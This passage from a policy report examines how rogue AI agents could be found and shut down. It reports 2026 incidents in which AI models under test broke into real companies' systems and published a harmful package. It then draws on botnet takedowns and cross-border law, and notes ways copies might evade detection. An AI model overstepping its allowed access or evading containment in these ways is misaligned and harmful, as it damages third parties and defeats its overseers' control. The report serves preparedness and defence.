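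Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that about 700 agents were involved in the attack. They were already taking part in OpenAI's test, so their number does not show that any agent had copied itself. The agents spread their activity across other companies' services, using accounts on four of them. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack was run partly from an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left unprotected. Modal's own platform was not compromised.

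Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems. Its monitoring software, which uses AI to sort alerts, flagged the break-in. Staff then removed the intruder's access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company published the disclosure on July 16, before it knew whose model was responsible. By then, it had found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

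OpenAI took longer. A monitoring tool had raised an alert about related activity on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI repaired the affected software and resumed its hacking tests two days later. A further alert on July 19 led to a wider investigation. The next day the two companies compared records and found the same outside account in both. By July 23, fifteen days after the agents had reached the internet, OpenAI reported that it had shut down the research model and its close relatives and locked their weights.

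On July 29 OpenAI found and shut down one more version of the model. It had missed this copy for six days, even though it controlled all the servers involved.

In its July statement, OpenAI lists the outside accounts that the agents used and does not mention any weights leaving the company. Going by that statement, the agents' activity spread outside OpenAI but the model did not, so OpenAI could stop them by turning off its own machines.

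OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is a judgement in hindsight by the company responsible. More concretely, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI wants such shutdowns to eventually become automatic.

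### Disclosures by other developers

The OpenAI disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests that day and found three incidents the next day (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The earliest dated from April. Two of the three victims had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

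None of the models in the first three incidents copied itself out of Anthropic's control. In one of those incidents, though, Claude published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public registry that programmers use. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. Although the package was not a copy of Claude, it illustrates how quickly a file can spread from a popular site.

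Meta and Google reported similar incidents, which they traced to test environments that had internet access by mistake. Britain's AISI found that Anthropic and OpenAI models had acted against real people and organisations during its tests. It contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). AISI was running the tests, so it didn't have to persuade anyone else to stop them. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations that may have been affected by its models.

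These incidents are better evidence about detection than about removal. Once Anthropic looked, it took a day to find three incidents, one of which had gone unnoticed since April. Ted Lieu cited the incidents as a reason to pass his AI Kill Switch Act in 2026, but acknowledged that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)).

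### What an order can do abroad

Suppose an agent runs copies of an open-weight model on five rented clusters. AWS hosts one in Virginia and another in Frankfurt. The others are with a French company in Paris, a data centre in Malaysia and a host in Russia.

An American court could order Amazon to stop the first two, since a court can generally require a company to act on machines it controls abroad. German law might still give the customer in Frankfurt a claim against Amazon. The French, Malaysian and Russian hosts could ignore the order unless they had business in the United States that a court could reach.

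Foreign courts do not have to enforce such orders either. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Later that year a federal court in California blocked enforcement of the order in the United States.

The formal way to get help from France or Malaysia is mutual legal assistance, in which one government collects evidence or seizes property for another's criminal case. It can be very slow. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests. In that time, a copy that started another every day would itself start about 300.

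Governments have created faster channels for cross-border requests, but mainly to obtain evidence. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. About 80 countries belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which provides 24-hour contact points and a quick way to have data preserved. Investigators can use preserved records to help trace the customer, but preserving the records doesn't shut down the machine.

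Persuading someone in the other country to act under local law is usually quicker. The French host can suspend the customer for breaking its terms, and French police can open their own case, because breaking into computers is a crime in France too. American investigators would have to send evidence that the host could check against its own records. They would also have to get the hosts to act at the same time, since an agent that noticed the first shutdown might use its remaining copies to start more.

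Russia might refuse altogether. The United States has legal assistance treaties with both Russia and China, but either country can reject a request it considers harmful to its sovereignty or security. American officials could then sanction the host, press foreign network companies to stop carrying its traffic, or try to disable the machines remotely, which Russia might treat as an attack.

A hosting company may keep its servers outside its home country. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian hosting company that had served ransomware gangs. Dutch police then seized 127 of its servers in Amsterdam. A state that refuses to cooperate with a shutdown is a much greater obstacle when the servers are on its own territory, and greater still when the state runs them itself.

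A state that would not normally help shut down an AI agent might do so if the agent threatened it too. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). But before helping, Chinese officials would have to believe that an agent attacking from American servers was out of control and not an American weapon.

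### Decentralised compute networks

On some networks, people rent out computing hardware without a central company. On Akash, for example, owners of machines bid for a customer's job, and the customer pays through a blockchain. No single operator can close the customer's account across the whole network. Each owner can still turn off their own machine, but authorities may have to find and persuade many owners in different countries. A small owner is also unlikely to have staff who handle complaints at night.

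Other networks divide one model among many machines. Petals, a research project that began in 2022, spreads a large model's layers across volunteers' computers, so no volunteer has to hold all the weights. To produce each token, data must pass through every layer in order. If the model is split among ten machines in different cities and each step adds 50 milliseconds, it can produce at most two tokens a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take more than eight minutes. Petals' developers reported about one token a second for a model with 176 billion parameters.

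An agent working on a task for weeks might tolerate this delay, but an agent trying to outpace human defenders could not. Splitting the model also makes it vulnerable, because the model stops working if all the machines holding any one part go offline.

These decentralised networks are also fairly open to inspection. Machines have to announce themselves to customers, so an investigator can join the network and list them. The list may give only each machine's internet address, in which case the local internet provider would have to identify the owner. Decentralised networks therefore make it much slower to deliver an order to every host. They do less to hide a large model, which still needs many fast chips close together to run well.

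### RAND's exercises and preparedness study

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) tested how American officials might respond to AI agents that had already spread around the world. RAND ran the scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times over two months starting in spring 2025 and published the results that October. In each two-hour session, participants played the senior members of the National Security Council and had to agree on advice for the president.

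In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

The participants' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both at once, so several asked for a faster way to trace AI attacks. All four groups wanted a back channel to China set up in advance for this kind of emergency.

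Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But participants thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down the affected machines. They did not know which machines it could turn off separately, and expected to need help from manufacturers, including foreign ones. Some wanted physical switches, because an agent might already control the software. Their ideas for attacking the agents ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

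Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once a rogue agent had spread that far. This is weak evidence about what AI can do, because the scenario assumed the worldwide spread. The exercises are better evidence about how prepared the government was, although only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations.

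Somani and colleagues' study, which RAND published that July, examined how developers and governments would detect a loss of control, escalate their response and contain the incident. It found no agreement on which warning signs mattered most and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Detection depended largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Containment might fail if a system gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed.

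OpenAI's experience a year later supports the point about thresholds. Its staff saw related activity on June 27, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but decided not to stop the test. Somani and colleagues recommended that developers agree in advance when to escalate an incident and practise doing so. They also wanted governments to consider mandatory incident reports and to track computing resources.

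In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". For the second kind, he recommends investing immediately in resilience to limit what an AI system could attack. During an incident, officials might not know which kind they faced. They could easily give up too soon, or cause enormous damage with a measure such as a global internet shutdown when finding the remaining copies would have been enough.

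### How easy copies might be to find

Copies would probably be easier to find than the Robot Insurgency scenario assumes. A frontier model needs dozens of accelerators, and their owner will usually either bill someone for them or notice that they are in use. An agent also needs accounts, money and new machines, all of which create records. Identity checks would add an obstacle at every provider that requires them.

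One copy can also lead investigators to others. Copies of the same system may use the same files, accounts and addresses, as OpenAI and Hugging Face found when they compared their records. If copies coordinate with each other, investigators can trace or cut the connections between them, as police have done with botnets. The arithmetic above doesn't include this effect, which could make the tenth copy much quicker to find than the first.

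Agents can also generate a lot of activity that defenders can detect. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack, most of which failed. Defenders can now use AI to search records of this activity. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to reconstruct the attack in hours, and estimated that this would usually have taken days.

However, the victims that Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing, and Anthropic itself missed one incident for seven months. A system trying to stay hidden could avoid the thousands of failed attempts that made OpenAI's agents conspicuous. According to The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

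The optimistic case is strongest for large models on rented chips in countries that cooperate, because the providers have records and can act on them. It is much weaker for small models on private machines, and it does not apply to weights stored on a disk, which investigators may find only when they search the place for another reason or when someone runs the model again.

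## Precedent: taking down botnets

A botnet is a network of computers and other devices that criminals have infected with malware and control remotely, usually without the owners noticing. In most botnets, the infected machines regularly contact command servers for instructions, such as to send spam or flood a website with traffic. The Dutch cybersecurity agency NCSC (2026) described a botnet of at least 17 million devices that criminals ran from 200 servers in the Netherlands.

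Botnet takedowns are the closest precedent for stopping an AI agent that has copied itself onto other people's machines. Unlike people who use file-sharing programs or Tornado Cash, the owners of hacked computers didn't choose to run the software and would normally be glad to have it removed. But the authorities still have to reach machines whose owners they don't know, often in countries where they have no powers.

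### How a takedown works

Investigators begin by mapping the network. They can run a captured copy of the malware in a laboratory and record which addresses it contacts. They also look for spare servers and backups that would let the operators rebuild.

Prosecutors then ask a court for sealed orders, so that the operators cannot learn of the plan from public records. The 2014 action against the botnet GameOver Zeus followed months of technical and legal work, according to *GameOver* (2014) by CrowdStrike, a security company that took part.

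To take down a botnet, hosting companies and domain registries (which manage website names) have to act almost simultaneously. If one command server stays online, the operators can use it to send the infected machines a new address. The Glassworm botnet had four ways of reaching its machines, including Google Calendar and a blockchain. TechRadar's *Adversaries are no longer just targeting products* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike, Google and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation cut all four at once on May 26, 2026.

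The authorities usually try to redirect the traffic as well as block it. The infected machines' requests for instructions then go to a server that investigators control, called a sinkhole. The sinkhole sends no harmful instructions and records the internet address of each machine that contacts it, so investigators learn where the victims are.

The malware is still on the machines at this point. Internet providers can notify the owners, who may not act. Police can also use the captured servers to send out a program that removes the malware, which is much faster but means changing other people's computers.

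### Conficker

In November 2008, the Conficker worm began spreading through a weakness in Windows. Each infected machine used the date to calculate a list of domain names and tried to contact them, so the worm didn't need a fixed command address. The worm's author could calculate the same list, register one of the names and wait for the machines to connect.

Microsoft, other companies and several domain registries formed the Conficker Working Group, which worked out in advance which domain names the worm would generate and registered or blocked them. Early versions of the worm generated 250 names a day. In March 2009 a new version appeared that would generate 50,000 a day from April 1, spread over about 110 domain endings, most of them national. The group had a few weeks to get registries around the world to cooperate.

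The Conficker Working Group regarded keeping the author from gaining control of the botnet as its biggest success, according to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*. That slightly overstates what it achieved, because by then infected machines could also pass data directly to each other. *Conficker Summary and Review*, published by ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names and was part of the effort, records another version starting up on already infected machines in April.

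The group had no power to clean other people's computers, and millions were still infected in January 2011, as Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011) reported. The group also never identified the worm's author, despite a $250,000 reward from Microsoft.

### GameOver Zeus

The GameOver Zeus botnet stole banking passwords, which its operators used to take more than $100 million. Researchers estimated that it had infected 500,000 to one million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States, according to the law firm Hunton (2014). The infected computers passed instructions to one another, so seizing one server would not have stopped the botnet.

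The operation began on May 30, 2014, with help from police in about ten other countries. Computerworld reported that courts in Pittsburgh had authorised investigators to redirect victims' computers to substitute servers. The Justice Department told the court that by July, all or nearly all the active machines were communicating only with a substitute server. The number of infected computers had fallen by 31%. More than two-thirds of the machines therefore still had the malware, but its operators could no longer use them.

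Researchers found a new version of GameOver Zeus that same month. It no longer used the network between machines, and its operators had to start infecting computers from scratch. American prosecutors had charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the original botnet, but he was in Russia, out of their reach. A $3 million reward offered in 2015 did not lead to a quick arrest.

### Emotet and Qakbot

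Emotet spread through infected Word documents attached to emails. Its operators sold access to the infected computers to other criminals, who used it to install ransomware and other malware. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries, including the Netherlands, Germany, Ukraine and the United States, took over its infrastructure of several hundred servers, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). American officials estimated that Emotet had infected 1.6 million computers in roughly the previous ten months.

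Police also arrested two people. ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* (2021) quotes a researcher who took part as saying that investigators had found and taken the operators' backups, and that recovery would be very hard. German police used the captured servers to send infected machines a file that removed Emotet on April 25.

Emotet nevertheless returned that November. A different botnet, TrickBot, had started installing it on the machines TrickBot controlled, according to Hong Kong's computer emergency team (HKCERT, 2021). Security companies had taken down 94% of TrickBot's core servers in October 2020, but the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 TrickBot victims over the next eleven months (Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, 2021). Emotet's operators had lost their servers and their infected machines, but they could still write the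 software and had a business partner to distribute it.

A similar operation against Qakbot, another botnet that criminals used to install ransomware, began on August 25, 2023, and involved the United States, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain, Romania and Latvia. The FBI found more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States, according to the Justice Department. It redirected their traffic through its own servers and instructed the computers to download an uninstaller. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reported that court orders covered the removal of the malware and the seizure of the botnet's servers.

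The operation included no arrests. In December 2023 Microsoft found a new version of Qakbot in emails to hotel companies. In May 2025 American prosecutors charged the alleged leader, a man living in Moscow, and said he had kept attacking companies by other methods after losing the botnet.

### Two operations in 2026

On March 19, 2026, American investigators seized domains and virtual servers used by four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Canadian and German police acted against the operators and infrastructure the same day. The Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports more than three million infected devices, mostly equipment such as video recorders, web cameras and Wi-Fi routers. The department thanked more than 20 companies and organisations for their help, including Amazon Web Services,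 Google, Oracle and the hosting company DigitalOcean.

The security company Bitsight was already monitoring the commands that Aisuru's operators sent, so it could measure the takedown's effect. Attack commands fell overnight from about 1,559 a day to zero, according to Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* (2026). The operators immediately tried to recover, and 123 new command addresses appeared in the week of March 24. Bitsight next saw the botnet working on April 15, and from then on the botnet averaged 521 commands a day, a third of the earlier figure. Bitsight may have missed activity on servers it wasn't watching, but it directly observed the same botnet before and after the takedown, which is rare.

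Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa in May on suspicion of running Kimwolf, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported. He has since been in US custody, but a newer version of Kimwolf was still active in August. Its infected devices find the address of their command server in a directory on Ethereum, the blockchain that Tornado Cash uses. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* points out that no registrar can take such an address away. The devices reach the blockchain through five public services, whose operators could in principle refuse the lookups, but the malware also has a backup address on the anonymity network Tor.

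The new version predates the March operation. Unit 42 (2026), the research team that analysed it, found it on February 3 and attributes its Tor backup to takedowns in December 2025. Lumen, a network company, had blocked more than 550 of the botnets' command servers over several months, according to FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets*. A long series of partial takedowns gave the developers time to adapt before the authorities seized the rest.

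The operation against **Sality** on August 31 is more relevant to AI because Sality had no command server. It had operated for more than twenty years, and for much of that time infected machines had passed instructions to each other. Every 40 minutes, each machine checked whether the other machines on its contact list were still online. It accepted any new contact that answered correctly, without checking that machine's identity.

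CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how the company disrupted the Sality botnet. It joined the network and got the infected machines to replace their real contacts with its own sinkholes, which are servers it controlled. Machines behind firewalls could not receive its messages directly, so they lost their contacts when they next connected to a sinkhole. This cut off more than 15,000 machines from the operator's instructions. Sality had infected over a million machines at its peak, according to Europol, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet*.

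CrowdStrike isolated the machines but did not clean them, and malware that Sality had already installed kept running. The machines checked a digital signature before accepting new software, so sending them an uninstaller was probably impossible without the operator's secret key. Shadowserver is instead working with internet providers to notify the victims, according to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

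### Fraud injunctions and multi-district warrants

American prosecutors have relied heavily on a law that lets them ask a federal court to stop an ongoing fraud. A companion provision covers illegal interception of communications, such as recording someone's banking password. The government first used this approach against a botnet in April 2011. A court in Connecticut issued a temporary order against the operators of Coreflood, which had infected hundreds of thousands of computers, and then extended it with a preliminary injunction, according to the Justice Department's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* (2011). The court also let the government run a substitute server that sent the malware on victims' machines a command to stop.

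An injunction like this suits a botnet that steals passwords better than one that only floods websites with traffic. In the March 2026 operation, investigators used seizure warrants for the domains and servers.

Neither tool clearly lets investigators search or change victims' computers, for which they normally want a search warrant. Until 2016, a federal judge could generally authorise searches only within the judge's own district. The United States has 94 federal districts, so prosecutors could in theory have needed 94 warrants for one botnet.

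Since December 1, 2016, an amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has allowed one judge to issue a warrant for remote access to all the computers hackers have damaged, if those computers are in five or more districts. The judge must be in a district where activities related to the crime may have occurred, and prosecutors must still show probable cause. The FBI used the new rule in April 2017 against Kelihos, a botnet that sent spam.

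The rule gives American judges no authority over computers in other countries, but the FBI's Qakbot servers also sent the uninstaller to machines outside the United States. Partner governments had agreed to the operation, though infected computers are usually also in countries that don't take part.

### Objections to changing private computers

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, tried to stop the Rule 41 change, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation campaigned against it. They objected that it would let the government hack large numbers of innocent people's computers with one judge's approval, and that Congress should have debated such a power. Instead, the judiciary proposed it as a procedural amendment, and it took effect because Congress did not vote to block it.

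Victims usually learn what happened only afterwards, if at all. In April 2021, after a court in Houston allowed it to delay notice, the FBI deleted malicious programs from hundreds of American email servers without first telling the owners. Rule 41 requires reasonable efforts to notify owners, but investigators may know only a machine's internet address.

A removal program could also damage the computer, which might be running a factory or a medical device. No widespread damage came to light after the Emotet and Qakbot operations, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because owners who don't know that police changed their computers are unlikely to blame the police when they fail. Owners may also wrongly assume that their computers are now safe. The Qakbot uninstaller left other malware in place (Industrial Cyber, *FBI, Justice Department launch multinational cyber takedown of Qakbot botnet*,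 2023), and so did the Emotet file.

Redirecting traffic is less intrusive, but it can still disrupt lawful users. In June 2014 Microsoft obtained a secret court order to take over 22 domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose service some criminals had used to control malware. Microsoft meant to filter out only the malicious traffic, but its systems could not handle the load, and many of No-IP's lawful customers lost their connections for days.

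These objections are reasons to limit what the police may do, but not to leave the malware alone. A court can restrict a removal program to one known file and forbid investigators from reading anything else. Investigators can test the program on common systems before using it, then publish what it did. If a sinkhole already keeps the operators out, cleaning the machines is less urgent, and the authorities can give owners time to do it themselves.

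### How long the takedowns lasted

| Botnet | Action | Next known activity | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Domain blocking from early 2009 | New version in April 2009 | None by January 2011 |
| GameOver Zeus | May 30, 2014 | New version after about six weeks | None in the operation |
| Emotet | January 2021 | After almost ten months | Two |
| Qakbot | August 25, 2023 | New version after three and a half months | None in the operation |
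| Aisuru | March 19, 2026 | After 27 days, at a third of its former rate | Alleged operator of the related Kimwolf, in May 2026 |
| Sality | August 31, 2026 | Too early to judge | None announced |

The operation against Emotet did some good even though the botnet returned. For ten months its operators could not sell access to new victims, and that lost income is substantial for a criminal business. The people whose machines police had cleaned were also better off, even if the malware later infected someone else.

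Kelihos suggests that arresting the operator makes a takedown last longer. Microsoft disrupted the botnet in 2011, and a group of security companies and researchers did so again in 2012, but new versions appeared both times. In April 2017 Spanish police arrested its operator, Peter Levashov, while the FBI was redirecting the botnet's traffic, and Kelihos did not recover. This is only one case, though, and two arrests did not end Emotet, perhaps because more of the group remained free.

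Even after a permanent takedown, someone else may take over the vulnerable machines. After authorities disrupted the RapperBot botnet in August 2025, Aisuru quickly expanded in its place, FastNetMon reported. The owners of the cameras and routers had not fixed the weaknesses that RapperBot had exploited.

### Applying the method to AI agents

Much of the coordination behind these operations would be just as useful against an AI agent running on many hosts. Investigators would need to find as many copies as possible before acting, keep their orders secret and get companies in several countries to act at the same time. The botnet cases show that hosts, registrars and police forces can coordinate in this way repeatedly.

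They would have to act faster, however. Europol had supported work against Sality since 2017, and the partners held weekly calls in the weeks before the action. An agent that copies itself every day, as in the earlier calculation, would leave no time for that preparation. Governments would need to agree on contacts and draft the court applications in advance, then fill in the addresses when an incident happens.

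A capable AI model is also much larger than malware, which often takes up less than a megabyte. Even a 13.5 GB model that fits on a laptop is more than 13,000 times that size. The cameras and routers in Aisuru could not run it, so a botnet of three million such devices would give an agent almost nowhere to put copies of its weights. The agent could still use the devices to hide the source of its traffic or to attack other systems, but it would have to keep copies of the model on far fewer and more powerful machines.

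The lack of a command server makes an AI agent harder to stop than any of these botnets. Sality had none either, but its machines could take on no new tasks once they were cut off from their human operator. A copy of an AI agent with its own weights could decide what to do next without contacting anyone. Isolating it from the other copies would stop them from coordinating, but it could continue its attack until someone found the machine it was running on and turned it off.

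Redirecting traffic would reveal an AI agent's copies only if they contacted each other or a common address. CrowdStrike could rely on Sality's weaknesses because the botnet's operator had no practical way to update the software on infected machines. But an agent that writes code might notice the false contacts and change how its copies communicate.

The method would work much better against copies that all depended on one hosted model. The company running the model could refuse their requests and also record where they came from, as a sinkhole does.

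Nobody has a legitimate reason to keep Emotet on an office computer, but a company might be using the same open-weight model that an AI agent copied onto its server. A removal program that searched for the weights could delete the company's lawful copy. Investigators would have to target the agent's own program and accounts, or ask the owner which copy to remove.

The American legal tools might not fit either. Rule 41's multi-district provision covers computers that someone has damaged without authorisation, so it could apply to servers an agent broke into but not to a laptop whose owner chose to run the agent. The hacking offence behind the provision also requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. If an agent acted against its developer's wishes, prosecutors might struggle to say who committed the crime, and an injunction against fraud would raise the same question of whom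 to name as defendant. No court has decided this. Congress could settle it by letting judges authorise the same measures against software that is damaging other people's computers, whether or not a person intended the damage.
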